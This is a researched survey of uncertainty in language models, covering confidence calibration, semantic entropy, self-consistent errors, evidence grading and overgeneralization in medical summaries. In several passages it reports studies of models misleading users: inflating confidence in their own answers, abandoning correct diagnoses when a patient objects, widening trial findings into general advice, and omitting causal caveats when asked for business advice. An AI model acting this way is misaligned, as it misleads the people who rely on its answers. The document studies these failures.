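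In the most extreme case, the model's stated confidence carried almost no information about whether its answer was right. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on small images of colorectal tissue. MedGemma gave the same confidence for 96% of them, and its AUROC was 0.499 on one set of images and 0.528 on another, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma 3, the general model Google built MedGemma from, did better, using nine different values and reaching an AUROC of 0.70.

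Models are overconfident partly because of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after this training on multiple-choice exam questions. Average accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but the calibration error (ECE) of the answer probabilities rose by 0.131. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 0.027 to the error. One reason, according to earlier work they cite, is that developers often use a second model to rate answers during training, and these rating models tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right.

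Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding only correctness often worsens calibration, because it doesn't penalize guessing. They instead subtract a Brier penalty, making the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence earns only −0.01, so the reward, like the Brier score, favors honest confidence.

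When Wang and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B, the model's stated confidence remained clustered. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not improve. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only the responses a model produces, so a model that almost never says "30%" gets almost no feedback on saying it. The training mostly moved the model between a few common values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. On a harder mathematics test, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

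To fix this, Wang and colleagues teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They collect 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples from each confidence level. This improved calibration and the ranking of answers with five reinforcement learning methods.

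A model can also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the hidden states (the numbers a model computes internally) of three small open models. They found one pattern that tracked how often the model answered correctly, with a correlation of 0.80 in one of the models, and another, almost unrelated pattern that tracked its stated confidence. When the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the two patterns pointed in largely opposite directions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced which components of a model produce the stated number and reached a compatible conclusion, that stated confidence depends on the answer the model has committed to but hardly on whether that answer is right.

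### Higher confidence in its own answers

If committing to an answer raises a model's confidence in it, the model should give the same answer a lower confidence rating when it seems to come from someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by asking the model to rate an answer and changing only where the answer appeared. They put it either in the model's own turn of the conversation, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message.

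All six models gave higher confidence to answers in their own turn. The difference averaged 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with the scale of phrases. The paper's headline result of up to 26% higher confidence comes from the last figure. The gap varied a lot between models. On the scale of phrases, it was 46 points for one version of Qwen3 and less than 3 for the largest Llama model. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the test, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points with the three methods.

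The researchers placed all four options of each question in the model's turn, one at a time, including ones the model would never have chosen. Since only one option can be right, the four confidence values should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198 and 315% when the answers seemed to be the model's own, and between 135 and 243% when they seemed to be the user's.

The test suggests a remedy, which is to present the answer as the user's and then ask the model how likely it is to be right. This needs no retraining, and on the scale of phrases it reduced the average ECE by 0.26. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit. Three of the four options were wrong, so anything that lowered the model's stated confidence would have reduced the error, even without separating right answers from wrong ones any better.

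A model's stated confidence may not separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate without attributing them to anyone. On average, the models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number. Changing a correct answer from one accepted form of a name to the usual form made a larger difference, raising confidence by 0.114.

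Saying that an answer is the user's is also different from arguing for it. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, MedGemma gave up 1.9% of its most confident diagnoses after a neutral follow-up question but 26.7% after the patient disagreed without suggesting an alternative. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 93.5% after such an objection. A user who wants a rating should therefore not reveal which answer they hope for or suspect.

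### Warnings and missing answers in medical questions

A doctor who learns that a patient's notes are incomplete should usually become less sure. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models do the same, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added increasingly strong warnings, from a note that some details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. Average confidence was only 1 to 4 percentage points lower with the strongest warning than with none. GPT-5's fell from 80.9% to 79.8%.

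The test shows that telling a model to be careful had little effect on the confidence it reported. The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a model that kept its confidence steady was arguably right to do so, because the questions still contained all the clinical information and accuracy barely changed.

Their other test is stronger evidence. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so that every other choice was wrong. GPT-4o chose the new option in 38% of cases, GPT-5 in 19% and Llama-3-8B in 16%. But GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave wrong answers with high confidence in 19% of cases, against 43% for GPT-4o. Even in this test, the right choice wasn't entirely clear, because when a question describes a patient fully and the list omits the right drug, "none of these" fits better than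 "insufficient information".

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used clearer options and told the models that one option might say that the right answer or necessary information was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly chose that option in about 80 of 100 cases and a wrong answer in the rest, whether the researchers had removed the right answer or the context. The model is newer, but the questions and instructions also differ, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model.

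### Recalibration and its limits

If a model's stated confidence is consistently too high, a tester can correct it. The tester collects answers whose correctness is known, groups them by stated confidence and calculates the share that was right in each group. The tester then uses that share in place of the model's number. In the earlier example of 200 claims, "90%" would become 70% and "60%" would become 50%. With 100 labelled answers in the first group, the 70% is uncertain by about 9 points either way.

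Because this correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, it can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones when a model like MedGemma gives nearly every case the same confidence. At best it replaces that one value with the model's average accuracy.

The correction also fits only the mix of questions used to produce it. Suppose a model always outputs a confidence of 90%, and is right on 80% of questions about common drugs and 40% of questions about rare diseases. A hospital that tests it on equal numbers of both will correct 90% to 60%. If a specialist clinic then uses the same model and correction only for rare diseases, the corrected confidence will still be 60%, but only 40% of the answers will be right.

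Liu and Cohan's results for GPT-5's hedging phrases show the same problem in practice, since confidence levels estimated on one task fitted other tasks much less well. Training a model to state better confidence scores doesn't necessarily avoid this. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a trained version of MedGemma reached an AUROC of 0.926 on the kind of medical image questions used in its training, but only 0.640 and 0.514 on two unfamiliar sets.

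A correction can fail even on the same questions if the prompt changes. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not carry over to another. The prompt also affects which measure seems worth correcting. The average difference in ECE between stated and token confidence was 0.304 when they read the token probability after the bare question, and switching to the original prompt shifted it by 0.287. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching prompts made the better measure the worse one. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to test it with the prompt they will use.

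The questions can also change over time. A correction fitted at a model's training cutoff doesn't account for errors caused by later events, so it can't remove the overconfidence that builds up as facts change. Refitting it helps only if the answer key is up to date.

### What readers infer from an answer

Most people never see a recalibrated confidence score. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted models' answers too much, and that longer explanations made people more confident even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

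Showing users an AI's uncertainty can raise their confidence in the AI and lower their confidence in themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in an AI's answers and in their own on a five-point scale. Without an uncertainty display, the averages were 3.24 for the AI and 4.28 for themselves. When a display showed uncertainty in the relations within the AI's reasoning, confidence in the AI rose to 3.52 and people's confidence in themselves fell to 4.09. The researchers suggest that people trusted the AI more because they could see its reasoning, and themselves less because the display made the task look harder.

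## Asking the same question many times and comparing the answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, so repeating a question can reveal its uncertainty without asking it to rate its confidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method that many later studies use as a baseline, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature. They target what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

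### How semantic entropy works

Comparing answers word for word would make a model look uncertain whenever it varied its phrasing, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text. The method therefore compares meanings, in three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with settings that let it choose less likely words as well as the likeliest ones.
2. Another language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that, given the question, neither can be true unless the other is.
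3. The semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. Another version weights the groups by token probability, but counting answers works about as well and can be used with models that return only text.

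The grouping sometimes separates answers that a reader would treat as the same. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers went into different groups and a correct answer looked like a confabulation.

The measured entropy can be zero even if a model sometimes gives a different answer. If it does so 10% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 35% of tests (0.9¹⁰).

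The score also applies to the question as a whole, so in the example above, the answer that came up six times and the one that came up once both get 0.90. High entropy is a reason to check, but only the group sizes show which answer the model gives most often.

### The original experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple arithmetic. The models answered from memory, without the passages that some of the datasets supply.

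Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the wording alone reached 0.691. A version of P(True), in which the model judges its main answer after seeing its other attempts, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether its answer was right reached 0.687. Semantic entropy doesn't need this training, and the classifier did worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

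The test counted every wrong answer, including errors a model makes consistently, which the method isn't designed to find. The researchers therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. 0.790 is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether an answer is wrong for any reason.

Comparing repeated answers doesn't always work better than asking a model to state its confidence. In their test of newer models, Meyer and colleagues also compared each answer with three further attempts. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash, well below the 0.937 and 0.956 for stated confidence. This check was cruder than semantic entropy because it matched text instead of meaning and could produce only four different scores.

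### Extra calls, and a version that avoids them

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them requires more calls. Each new answer must be compared with one member of every existing group, so ten answers require between 9 comparisons, if they all agree, and 45, if they all differ. A tester can reduce this work by stopping once the answers clearly agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated such a rule on sets of 50 answers. It stopped after 19.8 answers on average, and the majority answer was wrong no more often than when all 50 were used.

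In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) developed a method that needs repeated sampling only during training. They sampled ten answers to each training question and labelled its semantic entropy high or low. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict that label from the model's hidden states during a single answer. They didn't need the correct answers to train it. The probe also worked just before the model began to answer, although slightly less well.

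To check that the probe was tracking uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

On unfamiliar datasets, these probes had an average AUROC 2 to 11 points higher than probes trained to predict accuracy directly, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They didn't match full sampling, and they require access to the model's hidden states, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

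### Errors that are the same every time

Semantic entropy relies on errors varying between samples. If a model has learned a false claim from many documents, it may repeat that claim in all ten answers, which gives an entropy of zero. The same can happen with a benefit rate that has changed since the documents appeared. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

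In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. In tests of Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Comparing repeated answers therefore can't detect a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

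They then tested several detectors separately on the two kinds of error. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on the model's own hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states added | 0.94 | 0.86 |

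Semantic entropy's score of 0.46 follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors have almost no entropy, while right answers sometimes vary a little, so the errors can look slightly safer. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't fail by definition. The classifiers did best, but they had trained on labelled answers from the same set of questions. When they trained on the other set, their scores on self-consistent errors fell to 0.75 with one model and 0.83 with two.

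Reasoning before answering makes errors less common but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers and only three are identical, 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 30%.

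For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, this chance averaged 30% without reasoning and 49% with it. It rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five test sets. It also rose in the nine comparisons that could be limited to problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, so the increase wasn't just a result of reasoning leaving only the harder problems unsolved. But reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. With reasoning, a user gets fewer wrong answers, but repeating the question is less likely to reveal those that remain.

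High agreement can be a poor reason to trust an answer. Ding collected 265,000 model answers from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who ran GPT-4.1 models on hard science and mathematics questions. On the multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

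Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When the researcher shuffled the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. Some of the official answers appeared to be ambiguous or wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are. A smaller test with Claude models had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

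Models can repeat the same mistake on easier questions too. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three further attempts. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three.

### Comparing answers from different models

If one model repeats a mistake, another model may still give a different answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine the two signals. They score the similarity in meaning between pairs of answers, then add two quantities:

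- Variation within the model: 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers.
- Disagreement between models: how much less similar its answers are to other models' answers than to each other.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so its own variation is 0 and sampling it alone would not reveal the error. If the average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4, the disagreement is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the total is 0 + 0.6 = 0.6.

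To keep the number of answers equal, the researchers compared two answers from each of five small open models with ten answers from one. The combined score had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15 on questions that require facts from several documents. Disagreement between models was useful where sampling a single model had failed. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within the model, it was clearly higher for the wrong ones. On short factual questions, the combined score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to guessing, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

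Disagreement is less useful when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of an article can differ widely, so the method may flag both. When the method compares different models, it can also flag a correct answer that only one of them gives. For example, if a fact changed between two models' training cutoffs, their disagreement may reveal the change, but it makes the newer model's correct answer look as doubtful as the older model's outdated one. If the fact changed after both cutoffs, the models may agree on the outdated answer.

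A second model can also check an answer without generating its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the tokens are under that model. On a broad multiple-choice exam, this detected errors better than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

All these checks depend on models making different mistakes, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, whereas their general preferences for certain letters would have produced a match about 38% of the time.

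The two results are compatible. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly, while the 10 of 14 covers only questions both models got wrong. Open questions also allow many more wrong answers than four-option questions do. A second model will often expose a consistent error, but when it agrees, the answer may still be a mistake that both learned from similar data.

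### Finding the uncertain claims in a long answer

A long answer can contain both reliable and invented claims, so a single entropy score for the whole text is not very informative. Generating each sentence again doesn't work well either, because the new sentence may be about a person's family where the original was about their job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a model split the answer into claims and, for each claim, write six questions that it could answer. The original model answers each question three times. For each question, they compute the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then average the results over the six questions.

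One test of semantic entropy used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy found the false claims better than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True). It also took a lot of computing, with 18 new answers per claim, or about 129 per biography, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers. Most of the method's errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

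Another weakness is that the prompt for each new answer includes the text written so far, so an early error can influence the answers that should expose it. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a life story to match. Its other attempts at the biography were similar, so comparing them didn't reveal the error. When the researchers asked about the profession separately, the answers varied.

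One method asks up to three questions about each claim without showing the surrounding text. It measures how far the answers contradict that claim and earlier ones, and combines this with how often other versions of the full answer support the claim. A contradiction also counts against later claims, but less so as the text goes on. The method outperformed existing ones on two sets of long answers. It can detect details that a model invented to keep a story coherent, but not a false claim that the model repeats when asked separately.

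A simpler method, which may be enough for many uses, is to generate several complete answers and check what share of them support each claim in the original. If seven of ten do, the claim scores 0.7. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with more complex methods, including one based on the questions used in semantic entropy, and found that it did as well or better. The simpler method needs only ten extra answers for the whole text, although each claim must be checked against all ten.

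In Fan and colleagues' tests on biographies of lesser-known people, this simple check had an average AUROC of 0.833 across six models, but only 0.732 for GPT-4o. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) tested claim-level methods in four European languages and also found substantial room for improvement.

A developer can use these scores to remove doubtful claims before a user sees the answer. Bouchard and colleagues found this highly effective at making long answers more accurate. However, the filter can remove a true detail that the other versions left out, and it keeps any false or outdated claim that they all repeat.

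## Clinical claims stated more strongly than the evidence allows

A model can give the same answer to a medical question every time, even if the only research behind it is one small trial. The answer may be true, but a doctor who reads "this drug prevents relapse" can't tell whether one study supports it or twenty. Several research groups have tested whether models can detect how much evidence supports a claim, or preserve that information when they summarize studies.

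### What an evidence grade measures

GRADE has four levels of certainty (high, moderate, low and very low), which reviewers assign separately to each outcome of a treatment. A systematic review that uses it, *Can Resistance Training Prevent Breast Cancer-Related Lymphedema?*, lists the five things reviewers consider:

- Risk of bias: flaws in the design or conduct of the studies.
- Inconsistency: results that differ from study to study.
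- Indirectness: patients or treatments unlike the ones in question.
- Imprecision: too little data for a narrow estimate.
- Publication bias: missing studies, often ones with disappointing results.

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and drops a level or two for each serious problem. Observational evidence usually starts at low.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, grades services by letter. It recommends services graded A or B, suggests C services for selected patients, and advises against D services. An I grade means the evidence is insufficient. The letters reflect both the certainty of the evidence and the size of the benefit, so a service can get a D because strong evidence shows that it does more harm than good.

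The claim that hormone therapy protects the heart rested on observational studies, but a claim backed by a randomized trial can also turn out to be false. In 2001, a trial of about 1,500 patients in a Belgian intensive care unit found that keeping blood sugar tightly within the normal range cut deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the practice. In 2009, a trial of about 6,100 patients found that 27.5% of those under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the other patients. A good evidence grader in 2005 would have rated the claim that tight control saves lives fairly highly, even though a perfect detector of false claims would have flagged it.

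### Reading the grade from hidden states

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 open-weight models contain information about evidence strength and whether they output it when prompted. The study used 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. Four sources provided grades, which the study converted to the four GRADE levels.

| Source of graded claims | Claims | Basis of the grade |
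|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomized trials | 19,870 | An automated risk-of-bias score, ranked against the other trials |
| Practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | The support each practice seemed to have beforehand |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | The strength of the panel's finding |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The panel's letter |

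The researcher gave each model a claim and recorded the model's hidden state at the last token. He or she then trained a linear probe on 14,425 of these hidden states to predict the claim's grade, and used it to grade 3,093 new claims. Separately, the researcher prompted the models to rate the evidence for each new claim on the four levels, either with no examples or with eight.

The probe had a median AUROC of 0.718 across the models, averaged over the four grades. The models' stated grades were right for about 22% of claims, with or without examples in the prompt, while random choice among four grades would get 25%. Their median correlation with the true grade was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, compared with 0.34 for the probe. Without examples, six models gave no usable grades, mostly because they chose the same grade nearly every time or ignored the format.

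Larger models didn't do better. The best probe result came from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the worst from models with reasoning training. Medical training made no reliable difference.

A second probe separated claims with low or very low grades from the rest, with a median AUROC of 0.692. Tayebi Arasteh proposes using such a probe to warn clinicians about weakly supported claims. However, its median accuracy was 70.6%, and flagging every claim would have scored 72.9%, the share of test claims that were weak. Similarly, the first probe's median accuracy was 47%, below the 48.5% from answering "low" every time. AUROC doesn't depend on how common each grade is, so the probes did detect some difference between grades, but too little to replace a review of the evidence.

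The comparison also favored the probe, which learned from thousands of examples how this collection assigned its grades, while the models saw at most eight. For 96% of the graded claims, the right answer depended on how one trial's automated score ranked among thousands of others, which nobody could work out from a single sentence. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or some training might narrow the gap.

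### What the probe was detecting

The probe may have been recognizing vocabulary. If the better trials in a collection often mention "hazard ratios" and the worse ones "significant improvement", a program that counts words could guess the grade without any information about the trials. Tayebi Arasteh trained a classifier of this kind on words and short strings of letters, and its AUROC was 0.789, higher than the probe reached with any of the 22 models. Adding the hidden states to the word counts did not improve the result for any model and lowered it by 0.056 on average.

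The probe did better than a classifier that used only hedging, sentence length and word frequency, so its signal didn't come from those features alone. But the signal largely disappeared on claims from a new source. After training on two of the three grading frameworks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.520 on the third, close to guessing. On medical topics it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease.

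The perfect score is suspect because a claim's grade is closely linked to its source. Nearly all the claims with very low grades came from Trialstreamer, while most of those with high grades were overturned practices or community recommendations. Each source has its own style, so a probe can often predict the grade by detecting the source. When Tayebi Arasteh compared claims within a single source, the median AUROC fell to 0.599.

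The study also tested whether the probe was detecting truth instead of grade. On a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated, the pattern that tracked grades predicted truth no better than chance. This result is tentative because many of the grades in that set came from a rule of thumb, and only the low-grade claims could be compared without differences between sources affecting the result.

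The grades that small open models state in response to a simple prompt are of no use to a hospital. A word-based classifier can replace the probe and needs less computing. The hospital would need to test either tool on its own kind of claims. Tayebi Arasteh didn't test commercial models.

### How a summary widens a finding

Some overstatement is visible in the text. Suppose a trial reports: "Among 84 adults with mild hypertension, those who took magnesium for 12 weeks had systolic blood pressure 3 mmHg lower, on average, than those who took a placebo." A summary can widen this in steps:

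1. "Magnesium lowered blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension." The number of people, the duration and the size of the effect are gone, but the sentence still describes something that happened.
2. "Magnesium lowers blood pressure." The present tense and the missing population turn the result into a general rule.
3. "People with high blood pressure should take magnesium." This is advice, which also depends on side effects and on how magnesium compares with other treatments.

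Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for changes like those in the second and third steps. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Two experts coded each text as general or restricted. A third checked 100 texts without knowing who or what had written them, and agreement was good.

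Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, both when the model was simply asked for a summary and when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

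The paper's headline figure, that the first three models overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases, is the excess over the original 20. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in every model that received both requests except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. A lower temperature setting, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the odds of a general conclusion by 76%.

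They also compared summaries of 100 full medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for clinicians. The odds of a summary containing a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than this ratio. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a general conclusion, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or about 68% of the models' summaries.

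The abstract of a study on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added a conclusion about safety.

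Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measured changes in wording without assessing whether the broader claims were justified. Readers often want a summary to say what a finding means, and researchers generalize in their own discussion sections. The objection is correct. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is a present-tense claim about a whole class of drugs, and many large trials support it. The 73% is therefore not a rate of false statements. But someone who asks for a summary of one trial cannot tell from the summary that the model's claim is broader than the one in the trial report.

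The models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these models did not reliably produce the same overgeneralizations. One article is too few to show that newer models have improved.

A later experiment suggests one reason models write this way. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate scientific conclusions on five-point scales. Laypeople judged general present-tense claims broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. Across all raters, the past tense made a claim seem 0.36 points narrower and slightly more credible, while hedges such as "might" made it seem 0.30 points narrower but 0.14 points less credible. Writing summaries in the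 past tense could therefore help models limit overgeneralization without making true findings seem doubtful.

### Overstatement that begins in the paper

A faithful summary can still overstate the evidence if the paper already does. Models often have access only to abstracts, because the full articles are behind paywalls. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate the strength of the main claim in different sections of about 14,000 articles. In six of eight journals, including one on healthcare, the claims were weaker in the discussion than in the abstract. No person checked the ratings, because the aim was to learn how a model would interpret the text.

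Clinical abstracts can also make disappointing trials look successful, a practice researchers call spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites research that found spin in about 60% of sampled abstracts of trials with no statistically significant result for the main outcome. It also cites an experiment in which spin made clinicians more likely to judge a cancer treatment beneficial.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores such overstatement by comparing a paper's claims with its own results. Eight models extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, then found the passages, tables and figures relevant to each. The models scored how far each claim's wording went beyond that evidence, from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clearly overstated one. They did this once using only the paper and again with each peer review, which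 made the scores slightly stricter on average. The researchers then trained smaller models to find the evidence and predict the scores.

To test whether wording alone affected the score, researchers rewrote one finding several ways without changing the evidence. The finding was that the numbers a model uses to represent sentences move toward zero during training.

| Wording of the finding | Score |
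|---|---|
| The movement is one of several processes that organize the representations | 0.10 |
| The representations move toward zero, and more areas become well defined | 0.20 |
| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies" poorly represented areas | 0.60 |
| The researchers "formally prove" that the representations converge at zero | 0.85 |

The last version scored highest because the paper contained experiments and no proof. The best trained model's scores differed from the reference scores by 0.15 on average, so it can distinguish 0.2 from 0.85 but not reliably 0.2 from 0.3. The reference scores also came from models. Two computer scientists rated 30 claims as a check, and the agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A clinical version would need new training data and access to the full article.

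### Asking newer models about the evidence

Newer models can often recognize weak evidence but don't mention the weakness when someone wants advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro six business findings in which a correlation didn't establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI had cut labor costs by 15%, but they may also have differed from other firms in size and industry. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each response named a specific problem of this kind.

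When the prompt was for an academic examination of the causal relationships, 92 to 100% of responses named a problem, depending on the model. When it was for advice to present at a management meeting, only 7 to 18% did. Most of those came from a single scenario with the question "How should we judge this?", where 34 of 40 responses named a problem. In the scenarios where the request was for a plan or a justification, one of 200 did.

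Asking the models in a follow-up to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the share to between 73 and 100%. Both this request and the academic prompt mentioned causality, so the experiment doesn't show how cautious the models are after a neutral question. It does suggest that users should ask what the evidence supports before asking what to do. The scenarios weren't medical, and this approach may work less well for a patient's question.

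Models also grade evidence better when given the studies and a procedure to follow. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall ratings matched those in Cochrane reviews, a standard reference in medicine, for 57.5% or 70% of trials, depending on which treatment effect they assessed. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* also found agreement above chance, but clearly below the roughly 80% that some pairs of human reviewers reach. Risk of bias is only one of GRADE's five considerations, so these results don't show that a model can produce a full grade.

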